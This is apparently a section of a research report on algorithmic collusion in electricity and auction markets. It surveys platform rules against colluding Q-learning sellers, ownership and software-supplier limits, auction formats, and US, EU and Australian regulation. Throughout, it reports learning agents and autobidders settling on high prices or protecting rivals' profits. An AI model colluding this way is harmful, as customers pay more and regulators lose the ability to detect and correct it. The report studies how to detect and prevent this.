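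The two-supplier example suggests why extra supply might not prevent collusion. If the operator always sells 0.1 units, the Nash price falls from 0.33 to 0.30 and the fully collusive price from 0.50 to 0.45. Customers benefit, but the discount factor required for collusion is still 9/17, because the gain from deviating and the loss from punishment shrink in the same proportion. A tax or penalty can change which choice is most profitable, but the regulator would need to know what to penalize. High prices alone don't show collusion, because real prices also rise when power is scarce.

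In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) had a platform learn its own rule. The platform sets a threshold price and hides any seller that charges more. In their simulated online shop, two Q-learning sellers, each with a cost of 1, choose among five prices between 0.95 and 2.10. The market otherwise closely follows the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

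The platform commits to a rule and lets the sellers learn under it for 50,000 rounds. It then scores the rule by customers' surplus over the next 30 rounds, adjusts the rule and makes the sellers start exploring again. The researchers ran the training ten times, each for 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 trials. Customers' surplus came close to its maximum of about 0.94. The sellers always ended up at the lowest price that covered their costs, about 1.24. That is below the Nash price of 1.47 in Calvano's market, so the rule reduced market power as well as preventing collusion.

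The platform had to commit to a rule while the sellers adapted. Platforms that learned at the same time as the sellers did no better than the best handwritten rule, which showed customers only one seller at a time. But the platform didn't need to see the sellers' Q-tables, since it learned equally good rules from prices alone.

With a fixed threshold, customers got no surplus when sellers' costs changed to 1.38 or 1.67, because the sellers couldn't profitably charge 1.24. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices did much better, provided the platform had trained with random prices in about 40 percent of the scoring rounds.

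The experiment was easier for the platform than a real market would be. Sellers could choose from only five prices, so a tight threshold left them a single profitable choice. They also had little time to learn, since they were still choosing at random about 60 percent of the time when the researchers switched exploration off and began scoring. Sellers with more options and experience might find ways around a looser rule. In electricity, the operator can't hide an expensive plant if it needs that plant to meet demand. Brero and colleagues suggest trying their method on Abada and Lambin's battery market, where it has not yet been shown to work.

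### More owners, software suppliers and power lines

Dividing batteries among more owners reliably reduces market power. Using data from California and Texas, Anunrojwong and colleagues estimate that a single battery owner would achieve 85 percent of the possible cost savings in California and 79 percent in Texas. With five competing owners, the figures rise to 99 and 98 percent. But if those five colluded fully, they would behave like one owner and the improvement would disappear. Simulations of batteries controlled by learning agents also show benefits from dividing up ownership, but they don't clearly separate the effect of less collusion from that of less market power.

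Competition also lowers battery profits, which could discourage investment. Columbia Business School's summary of an earlier version of the research recommends encouraging more batteries and competition first, and introducing rules against market power once the market is more established.

Separate ownership may not prevent collusion if the owners use the same software. Eschenbaum detected protection of rivals' profits only when a software supplier ran more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity bidding close to the clearing price, which corresponds to roughly 20 percent of all installed battery capacity. Where he detected it, the supplier's capacity close to the clearing price belonged to 2.2 companies on average.

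A regulator could limit each supplier to 20 percent of a region's battery capacity, which would require at least five suppliers. Tesla has more than half of the matched capacity in Queensland and Victoria. The 20 percent figure is a rough guide because it comes from two suppliers in one market. A supplier below it could still exceed 30 percent of the relevant capacity on some evenings. But a limit could help customers even if no software protects rivals' profits, since shared forecasts alone widen price swings in Eschenbaum's theoretical model.

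Some owners would have to give up the software they prefer, and the replacement might schedule their batteries less well. The operator would also have to find out which software each battery uses. AEMC staff suggest that bidders could disclose whether automated software produced their bids, and adding the supplier's name would be a small extra step.

More line capacity lets distant plants compete. In simulations by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, markups were much lower without line limits, but the researchers only compared fixed limits with no limits, so their results don't show how much capacity would be enough. In the two-location example from the section on power grids, the line carries 500 megawatt-hours and the expensive generator must supply the remaining 300. If the operator expanded the line to 790, customers would still need 10 megawatt-hours from that generator, and its owner could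 still bid any price up to the cap. The generator would lose its market power only when the line reached 800. A partial expansion could therefore cost a lot and have little effect on prices, although it would reduce the profit from a high bid. AEMC staff note that batteries in the right places could also reduce the effect of congestion on prices.

### When customers can use less

Responsive demand means customers use less electricity when the price rises. Suppose two generators can each serve the whole market at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. Customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours when the price is $50, and the price cap is $100. If the generators compete on price, they charge $50 and make no profit. The table shows the most profitable collusive price for three kinds of customers.

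| Reduction in use per $1 increase | Collusive price | Electricity sold | Joint profit from collusion | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 1,000 MWh | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 MWh | $100 | 750 MWh | $37,500 | $43,750 |
| 20 MWh | $75 | 500 MWh | $12,500 | $18,750 |

With the most responsive customers, the generators earn three quarters less from colluding, and the price rises half as much. But the shape of demand doesn't make this kind of collusion harder to sustain, as explained in the first section. It requires a discount factor of at least 1/2 in all three cases.

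Responsive demand might do more to prevent naive collusion. Douglas and colleagues found that some bandit algorithms tended to collude only when competitive profits were less than about a quarter of collusive profits, and responsive demand can narrow the gap between the two. Nobody appears to have tested this with learning generators.

Responding to prices every five minutes also requires software. Home batteries and appliances would probably need automated bidding, and a few companies might control large fleets of them. In Abada and Lambin's simulations, batteries in fleets like these learned to collude.

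### Selling power in advance

A generator doesn't benefit from a higher market price on output it has already sold at a fixed price. Suppose each of the two suppliers in the first section has sold 0.2 units in advance. The Nash price then falls from 0.33 to 0.20, and the collusive price falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Each supplier's gain from full collusion falls by 64 percent, from 0.0139 to 0.005 per round.

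Companies may also sign such contracts voluntarily. Anunrojwong and colleagues cite a model by Allaz and Vila in which producers with market power sell in advance to increase their profits, and withhold less as a result. A similar incentive led the battery owner in the earlier example to sell more when it could trade twice.

The protection that contracts provide may weaken over time. AEMC staff point out that if collusion keeps market prices high, buyers will expect high prices and new contracts will become more expensive. Patient companies could therefore accept a smaller gain now and profit when they renew their contracts. The staff still expect contracts to reduce the risk on balance, because companies value predictable revenue. Private contracts also complicate investigations, because a company's bids may look irrational to someone who doesn't know how much it has already sold.

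### One price for everyone, or pay as bid?

Most electricity markets pay every seller a uniform price, set by the most expensive accepted bid. Pay-as-bid markets instead pay each seller its own bid. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) shows that a uniform price can make collusion easier to sustain than pay-as-bid does, because one seller can bid low without earning less.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and can each supply 0.4 units, and customers buy 1 − P units at a price of P. Joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5. Under pay-as-bid, both sellers bid 0.5 and earn 0.125 each. Either could bid slightly less, sell all 0.4 units and earn almost 0.2.

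With a uniform price, one seller can bid 0.2 and the other 0.5, and both receive 0.5 per unit. The low bidder sells 0.4 units and earns 0.2, which it can't improve on. The high bidder sells 0.1 units and earns 0.05. If the high bidder undercut the low bid, the price would fall to 0.2, so its best deviation is to bid 0.3, which earns only 0.09. The sellers can share the profit equally by swapping roles every round. If any deviation ended collusion for good, full collusion would require a discount factor of about 0.36 with a uniform price and 0.68 under pay-as-bid.

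*Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* also finds that a uniform price can sustain full collusion in cases where pay-as-bid can't, although sellers may have to withhold capacity. When England and Wales switched to pay-as-bid, the regulator expected more competition and lower prices.

Other evidence favors a uniform price. *Competition and Cooperation in Divisible Good Auctions* (Sade, Schnitzlein and Zender, 2004) reports an experiment in which pay-as-bid auctions were more susceptible to collusion, contrary to theoretical predictions. AEMC staff also consider pay-as-bid riskier, because bidders have more reason to coordinate when they need to guess each other's bids. Guessing can also lead a cheap plant to bid too high in the hope of a better price and lose its place to a more expensive one.

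The advantage Fabra found for pay-as-bid also disappears when sellers are patient enough to collude under either format. With auctions every five minutes, owners easily meet both patience thresholds in the example, and so do agents with the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used. Which arrangement the agents can find matters more. Taking turns requires them to coordinate their roles, whereas under pay-as-bid they only need to settle on the same high bid. Among learning buyers, the better auction format depended on the bidding software, so it would be premature to switch a power grid to pay-as-bid to prevent algorithmic collusion without a similar test on learning generators.

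## What do laws and regulators require?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies only when competitors have made an agreement, and courts have generally held that tacit collusion isn't one. Three power companies break the law if they agree to bid $60 per megawatt-hour instead of $50. If each bids $60 because it expects the others to do the same, they have probably done nothing illegal, even though customers pay just as much.

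*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) gives the example of Martha's Vineyard, an island where four of the nine petrol stations faced claims that they had fixed their prices. Their prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than those on nearby Cape Cod. The court had no evidence of an express agreement, and it noted that each station could easily see and match the others' prices.

### Why the law requires an agreement

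Sethi gives two reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion. First, it's hard to prove, since three companies that raise their bids on the same evening may all be responding to the same heatwave. Second, courts have no good remedy. Judges could set prices themselves or stop firms from publishing them, but either could do more harm than the collusion.

A court can't sensibly order firms to ignore their rivals. Suppose a firm doubles its sales by cutting its price. In a market with 100 equal firms, each rival loses about 1 percent of its sales and may not react. With only three firms, each rival loses half its sales and will almost certainly react. Any competent manager in the three-firm market would consider that reaction before cutting the price.

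Australian law also prohibits "concerted practices", meaning cooperation that falls short of an agreement. But it is unclear whether this prohibition covers algorithmic collusion in the electricity market, according to a 2021 article by Chan that AEMC staff cite. Chan suggests extending it to companies that knew about the collusion and took no reasonable steps to prevent it, and using economic analysis of the market as part of the evidence.

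### Could algorithmic collusion count as an agreement?

Sethi argues that neither reason for tolerating tacit collusion applies when software sets the price, because investigators can test the software and a court can ban a collusive algorithm without setting prices or banning all pricing software. He thinks using such an algorithm should count as a "tacit agreement", a category of illegal conduct that also includes some exchanges of information between rivals. He proposes a different test for each way software can keep prices high.

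| How prices stay high | What has happened in US courts | Sethi's test |
|---|---|---|
| Firms agree on prices and use software to apply them | An online poster seller pleaded guilty in 2015 | None needed |
| Programmers write rules that respond to rivals' prices | A judge let a case against Amazon continue, but under a different law | Look for such rules in the code |
| Separate agents learn to keep prices high | Not yet tested | Run the agents in a simulation and look for rewards and punishments |
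| Firms use the same pricing service | An appeals court found no agreement in a hotel case | Check whether prices rise as more firms subscribe |

Courts have mostly taken a narrower view than Sethi. In the Amazon case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that an algorithm called Project Nessie raised prices when it predicted that other online shops would follow, and reversed the increase if they didn't. The FTC says this earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018. The judge considered that Amazon had acted alone, which Section 1 doesn't cover. The FTC can still use its own law against unfair competition, but only if it shows that Amazon intended to harm competition. Such intent could be hard to show if a learning agent's owner had only told it to maximize profit.

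In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors don't form an agreement just by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Sethi's argument is more convincing for written rules than for learning agents. Code can show that a programmer told the software to match every price increase. But Chica and colleagues showed that the same Q-learning code can settle on a high price or a competitive one, so a court would have trouble specifying which code to ban. Sethi's simulation test would also share the weaknesses of the forced-deviation test, including its false alarms. So his claim that a ban would not harm legitimate software seems too optimistic.

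### Why a shared supplier may be easier to reach

An investigator may find no contact between companies that train their agents separately. If the companies share a supplier, the investigator can examine contracts, product documents and data transfers. Evidence that the supplier used one customer's private data to set another's bids would point to collusion much more strongly than similar prices would.

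The hotel ruling shows that a shared subscription may not be enough by itself to establish a violation. Sethi's test would add evidence about prices, but investigators would also need a comparison group, like the stations without local competitors in the German petrol study.

### European rules for algorithmic energy trading

REMIT, the EU regulation on the integrity and transparency of wholesale energy markets, imposes duties on European energy firms whether or not anyone can prove an agreement to collude. The EU tightened the regulation on May 7, 2024. The aims in the text adopted by the European Parliament (2024) include more transparency, closer monitoring and better protection against market abuse.

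REMIT counts trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. This covers both fixed rules and learning agents. The Dutch energy regulator, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), lists the main duties in *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*. Firms must:

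- keep their trading systems resilient, with limits that prevent erroneous orders;
- prevent their algorithms from manipulating the market, for example when two algorithms react to each other and send misleading signals about supply and demand;
- keep records of how they developed and used their algorithms for five years;
- tell the national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy agency, that they trade by algorithm.

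The regulator can demand information and fine firms that don't comply. But the firms' duties mostly address malfunctions and manipulation. A firm whose agents gradually settled on a high price might well comply with all of them, because the agents' bids wouldn't be erroneous or misleading. The firm's records could still be useful in a collusion case if they included training logs.

### What Dutch regulators have found

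ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024) found that algorithms were already widespread in short-term electricity trading and increasingly common in gas. Most still followed rules that traders had set, but self-learning algorithms were slowly appearing. Every firm that took part said it had safeguards, such as price limits or a way to stop all automated trading at once.

ACM didn't check whether these safeguards worked. It conducted 12 interviews and surveyed a larger group of traders, about 20 percent of whom responded. It didn't analyze trading data or examine the algorithms in depth, so the study can't show whether any of them colluded. ACM is looking at the risk of collusion separately.

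ACM (2025) followed up by asking traders about their controls, and named algorithmic collusion as one of the risks. *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*, published that December, reports the results. All the firms said they checked orders before sending them to the market, but their procedures for developing, testing and approving algorithms were limited. Some monitored for unusual trading automatically, while others did so by hand and only occasionally. ACM planned to focus the following year on clear responsibilities, record-keeping, order limits and regular testing. Regular testing would be a natural place to check for collusion, but ACM's list doesn't mention such checks.

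The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, warned in April 2026 that AI trading systems can contribute to market manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The AFM expects firms to show where they use AI, make their models explainable and retest algorithms after major changes. The warning concerns capital markets. One of its examples is a scheme that promoted Chinese funds through social media and fake analyst videos, which has little in common with generators bidding in an electricity auction. The warning may be more relevant to energy derivatives, which the AFM also oversees.

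### Australia's three-way dilemma

AEMC staff wrote their paper on algorithmic collusion in July 2024, but the AEMC published it only in September 2025 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*). The staff describe three unattractive options. Regulators could wait until collusion happens, by which time customers would already be paying for it. They could try to detect it, which might be prohibitively expensive. Or they could ban pricing algorithms and lose the benefits, such as faster decisions and easier entry for small companies.

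The staff recommend publishing less data, making demand more responsive, and forming a working group with the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the electricity market's rules, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition law.

Existing electricity rules prohibit false or misleading bids, but they allow a company to change its bid based on its own expectations, even unreasonable ones. A high bid isn't false just because an agent has learned that high bids are profitable. The rules also require companies to have staff available at all times. AEMC staff had heard that some companies with autobidders had no traders on duty overnight, which would break this rule. Fluence (2026) disputes this, saying every plant has at least one trader on shift around the clock.

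### New guidance on automated bids

In March 2026, the AER asked for views on new guidance for automated bidding. AER (2026) distinguishes software that follows preset rules from AI systems that use the data they receive to work out how to bid. The AER considers the risk of collusion greater when several companies use the same AI supplier and the software treats their combined capacity as a single block.

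The AER had planned to finish the guidance in September but postponed it because the market operator had proposed pausing a related reform that would let home batteries and other small resources bid in the market (AER 2026). In the meantime, the AER issued a shorter document, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), on August 5. The bulletin isn't binding and leaves out some of the ideas from March.

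| Idea in March 2026 | August 2026 bulletin |
|---|---|
| Companies remain responsible for automated bids | Included |
| Software suppliers may be liable for breaches they are involved in | Included |
| Companies mark automated changes to bids with a code | Left out |
| Companies certify and test every bidding model | Suggests routine checks of outside suppliers' software |
| Companies can suspend or change a model at any time | Warns of higher risk if companies can't check or adjust bids |

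The part of the bulletin most relevant to tacit collusion is about shared suppliers. The AER expects each company to bid independently, based on its own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. It reminds companies that cartels, bid rigging and concerted practices can lead to civil or criminal penalties. It also suggests logging the inputs, decision logic and outputs for each automated bid, which could help an investigator check whether one customer's data had influenced another's bid.

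Independent bids might not solve the whole problem, however. An autobidder that overestimates its battery's effect on the price could bid too high without using any rival's private data or breaking the law.

The Justice and Equity Centre's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) calls the March proposals too weak. The centre, a consumer advocate, argues that marking automated bids wouldn't reduce collusion and that a proposed duty not to interfere with the market's "efficiency and integrity" is too vague to enforce. It wants the AER to have the power to assess a company's bids across its whole portfolio, which would help with batteries whose owners also run other plants.

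Fluence, by contrast, considers existing law sufficient and wants regulators to show evidence of specific risks before the government adds rules. It wrote this in January 2026, before Eschenbaum's battery study provided some evidence, though not proof, that Fluence's software protects rivals' profits.

### Should the law judge purpose or effect?

Australia also has a separate law against misconduct in energy markets. In *Strengthening the PEMM provisions in the Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2025), the federal energy department (DCCEEW) asked for views on banning manipulation across markets, such as moving the electricity price to profit from a financial contract. The consultation closed in January 2026.

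One option was an effects test, which would judge conduct by its impact on the market, whatever its purpose. It would suit learning agents because investigators wouldn't have to show what an agent or its owner intended. Origin Energy objects that the test would make cases much easier for the regulator to prove and could discourage ordinary trading, which would raise customers' costs. That concern has some basis because, as the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission to DCCEEW consultation paper on Strengthening the PEMM provisions* (2026) points out, the same market outcome could result from normal business, careful risk management or manipulation. An effects test would still need a way to rule out scarcity and legitimate caution.

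ACCC (2026) recommends that the ACCC transfer its electricity-specific powers to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) and keep its general powers under competition law. The AER would then have most of the market expertise, but the ACCC would still handle cartel cases, so the two would need a reliable way to refer cases to each other.

### Enforcement so far

The US pricing-algorithm lawsuits that Sethi lists concern markets such as rental housing, hotels, health insurance and food, not electricity, spectrum or computing. The poster seller who pleaded guilty in 2015 had arranged with other sellers to fix prices, so that case didn't test whether agents can break the law by learning to collude. In Australia, nobody had tested algorithmic pricing under competition law when AEMC staff wrote their paper.

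REMIT and Australia's electricity rules don't cover spectrum or computing capacity, so general competition law matters more there. But a spectrum manager or cloud provider could make it a condition of entering its auctions that bidders name their software supplier, keep logs and bid independently, even before a court decides whether learning agents can form an agreement.
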